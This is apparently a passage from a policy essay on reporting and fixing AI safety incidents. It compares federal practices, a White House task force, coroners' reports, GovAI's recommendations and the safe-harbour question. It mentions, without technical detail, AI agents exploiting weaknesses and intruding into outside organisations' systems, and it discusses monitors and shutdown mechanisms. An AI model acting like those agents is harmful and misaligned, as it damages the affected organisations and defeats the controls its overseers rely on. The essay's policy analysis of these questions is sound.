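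**The voluntary practices.** On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They are more specific about repairs than any of the laws above. Before restarting the agents, a developer should do the following, according to the National Law Review:

- rebuild the affected systems from versions it has verified
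- patch or report the weaknesses the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work
- write down the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted
- prepare an after-action report

The fourth item would be particularly useful in a registry. A written record of OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations in July would have shown who thought the fix was enough and what they knew about the earlier message board.

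The practices recommend outside auditors and ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with incident responders at affected organisations. They also invite developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, the NIST centre that tests advanced AI. Developers are not required to send these reports, or to tell CAISSI later whether the stronger controls worked. Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking generally don't count as control incidents, so many of the flaws that security researchers find would have to be reported through another channel.

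CAISSI may also struggle to do much with the reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want the center's findings to stay independent. NIST plans to revise its general guidance on responding to incidents, but MeriTalk found no deadlines in NIST's road map.

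The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the start of a 120-day window, which would end in mid-February 2027. Hoefer reports that at the same meeting the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*.

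Two days later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Clayton also said the task force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. A registry would be the natural place to record whether Anthropic took these corrective actions.

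CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates for parts of the accord. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January a committee of its board should aim to review compliance. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a date for incident reporting, and the White House had not announced a finished process when that article was published.

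The auditors could matter more than the October statement if their contracts cover fixes. An auditor asked only to "monitor model safety" could examine the current model without reviewing last summer's failures. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it also matters who hires the auditors, and here the developers are hiring them.

### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Inquests in England and Wales are the closest long-running example of a duty to reply with no penalty for failing to. When a coroner finds a danger that could cause more deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever has the power to act, such as a hospital, a company or a government department. The recipient must reply within 56 days, saying what it has done or will do, and by when, or explaining why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner can't order a change, and nobody can fine a recipient for ignoring the report.

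*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 of these reports, written between 2013 and 2022. Because one report can go to several recipients, coroners should have received 1,245 replies. The judiciary's website had no copy of 630 (51%) of them.

Some of the 630 recipients may have replied to the coroner without the reply reaching the website, so the true share of missing answers could be much lower. These deaths all involved medicines, and recipients of other reports may behave differently. But for about half of the recipients, nobody outside the system could tell after a decade whether they had replied, which is a poor result for a legal duty that requires only a letter.

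The Chief Coroner has since begun publishing the names of recipients that do not reply. This should help with well-known organisations, which would find being named embarrassing, but it does nothing about recipients that promise action and then don't take it. The coroner's role ends when the reply arrives, and no official body is responsible for checking that the hospital or company did what it promised. Even a 100% response rate would therefore show only what recipients said they planned to do.

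Frontier developers would probably answer more often than the recipients of coroners' reports. There are only a few of them, they have legal departments, and journalists would notice a missing reply. In the White House's case, though, there is no deadline. Even under the coroners' system, each recipient is told which danger to address, how long it has and what an acceptable answer contains. An AI reporting process could copy those three features without any new power to punish.

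### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations for the state and EU rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to establish more reliably which agent did what, and whose it was.
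5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, follow up to make sure they make the changes, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have extended California's law to the Hugging Face breach, and probably to the events of May and early July. The third goes beyond the study by METR and Redwood Research, whose scope and dates OpenAI had set. Attribution matters because an affected organisation may find traces of an intrusion without knowing whose agent left them, and so not know whom to ask for a fix.

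The seventh would create a corrective-action registry, or at least the records for one. The developer writes the corrective-action plan. Someone else has to follow up on it, because a developer that confirms its own changes adds nothing to its first report. Sharing the lessons requires a body that can remove confidential details and still leave enough for another company's engineers to use.

None of the rules has all three parts. The EU's code requires the plan and regular updates but no check. SB 53 provides a little sharing through its anonymised summary, which can't include fixes that developers didn't have to report. The simplest amendment to SB 53 would add a fifth item to the report, the corrective action and its due date, and require a second report on that date. A developer whose fix was late would still comply if it reported the delay. This would add little work, and officials could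 see from a list of dates which fixes had stalled.

Checking fixes would take more resources, as ICAO's backlog of more than 11,000 unvalidated plans showed. A state that received ten critical incident reports a year could still have somebody retest every fix. If near misses became reportable, it would have to retest only a sample.

### The case against broad duties

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can burden developers while producing little useful information (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Thierer would limit the rules to critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

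The volume of reports could become a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of flagged cases. If they had to report 30,000 of them, an official who read ten a day would need 3,000 working days, or nearly 14 years, to read them all. Companies that fear a penalty for leaving something out also tend to report everything, which would make the serious cases harder to find.

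This argument is stronger against requiring full reports on every near miss than against covering near misses at all. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that supports a national incident database, suggested mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similar events, and voluntary ones for near misses. GovAI would make near-miss reports mandatory too. A compromise would be to require a full report on any near miss that led to a corrective action, and a quarterly count of the rest. Corrective action is a convenient test of importance because companies rarely pay engineers to fix trivial problems. But this rule would give developers a reason to describe corrective actions as routine improvements.

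Early deadlines can produce unreliable analysis, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. OpenAI's timeline supports this warning, since a report on 9 July would have been wrong about both the diagnosis and the repair. A company may also be reluctant to withdraw an explanation it has given regulators.

Staged reports, like those in the Shared AI Findings Exchange's draft, are one way to let developers report before they know the cause. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let developers file a first report and add to it later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, and the EU's code provides for updates every four weeks. SB 53 does not require a cause at all, so its reports may be accurate but of little use to an engineer. A registry could accept an early account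 marked as provisional and require a cause only when the developer proposes the fix.

Lawsuits are the hardest objection to answer, because a candid record can help a claimant as much as an engineer. The federal practices add to the problem because they ask for after-action reports but don't address legal privilege. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate, so that the results stay protected. If companies follow this advice, or McGregor's similar advice, the root cause might never reach a registry.

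Jeanmarie argues that reporting can reduce the risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of lessons learned and improvements made is evidence of that. The record would help a company that completed its fixes, but it would hurt one that listed a flaw in March, promised a repair by May and was sued over the same flaw in August. Developers therefore have a good reason to finish the fixes they have already reported, but also a good reason not to report in the first place.

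McGregor also argues that, without good safety statistics, customers will blame the most responsible companies for harm that the least responsible one caused. Careful developers therefore stand to gain from a reporting duty that binds everyone.

### Safe harbour and the people who were harmed

"Safe harbour" can mean several kinds of protection. A regulator might promise not to fine a company that reports its own failure, which is the reduced penalty that economists have modelled. A law might keep the report out of court or limit the damages that injured people can claim. The first protection does injured people little direct harm, although they lose the benefit of any official finding against the company. The other two can leave them without compensation.

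Suppose an AI agent leaks the private data of 100 people, who lose $10,000 each. If they can use the developer's incident report in court, 60% of them win, compared with only 20% if they can't, because they have no other way of showing what the developer knew. Keeping the report out of court therefore costs them $400,000 in total. If the report helps other developers prevent two leaks of the same size, it saves $2 million, but those savings go to people other than the original 100.

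The 100 people lose something only if the developer would have written the report without legal protection, because otherwise they would have had no report to use. Protection is therefore easiest to justify for voluntary reports and near misses, where often no one has been harmed. The case for it is weakest for serious incidents that the law already requires a company to report, because protection then takes away evidence that would otherwise exist. This is partly why GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense. A pilot restricted to near misses could test whether protection brings in more reports without anyone losing a claim.

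American aviation has a partial solution for serious accidents. Neither side in a lawsuit for damages can use the NTSB's accident report, which includes its conclusion about the cause, but both can generally use its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's analysis of why an agent failed and leave the logs, the dates and the model version open to the courts. Injured people would still be worse off than if they had the analysis, because they would have to pay an expert to interpret the logs. They would be much worse off if the developer had deleted the logs, so GovAI's recommendation on safe harbour would need to be adopted together with its recommendation on preserving data.

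Lawmakers could also let a developer keep the protection only if it notified the people affected, entered a corrective action with a due date and passed an outside check. If the developer missed the date without explanation, or the outside tester found that nothing had changed, the report would become available to claimants. This would give regulators a sanction even where the law sets no fine. Some companies would choose not to report, as in the earlier example where following up on fixes discouraged reporting. That loss seems acceptable, because a company that would report only if nobody checked its repair would contribute mostly unverified claims.

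The US government has moved towards legal relief without any such condition. In November, officials on the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, which cites Bloomberg. That article presents the relief as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's report of the 12 November meeting fits Geller's version better, because it mentions critical infrastructure operators coming forward without fear of legal consequences.

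Under Geller's version, relief would go to an organisation in Hugging Face's position, not to the developer whose agent broke in. That would help by encouraging victims to report, since several of the organisations affected in 2026 learned of the intrusion only from the developer. But it would not change developers' own reasons for staying silent. Under either version, the relief concerns enforcement by agencies, so a developer could still face private lawsuits. Neither account mentions a requirement to fix anything in return.
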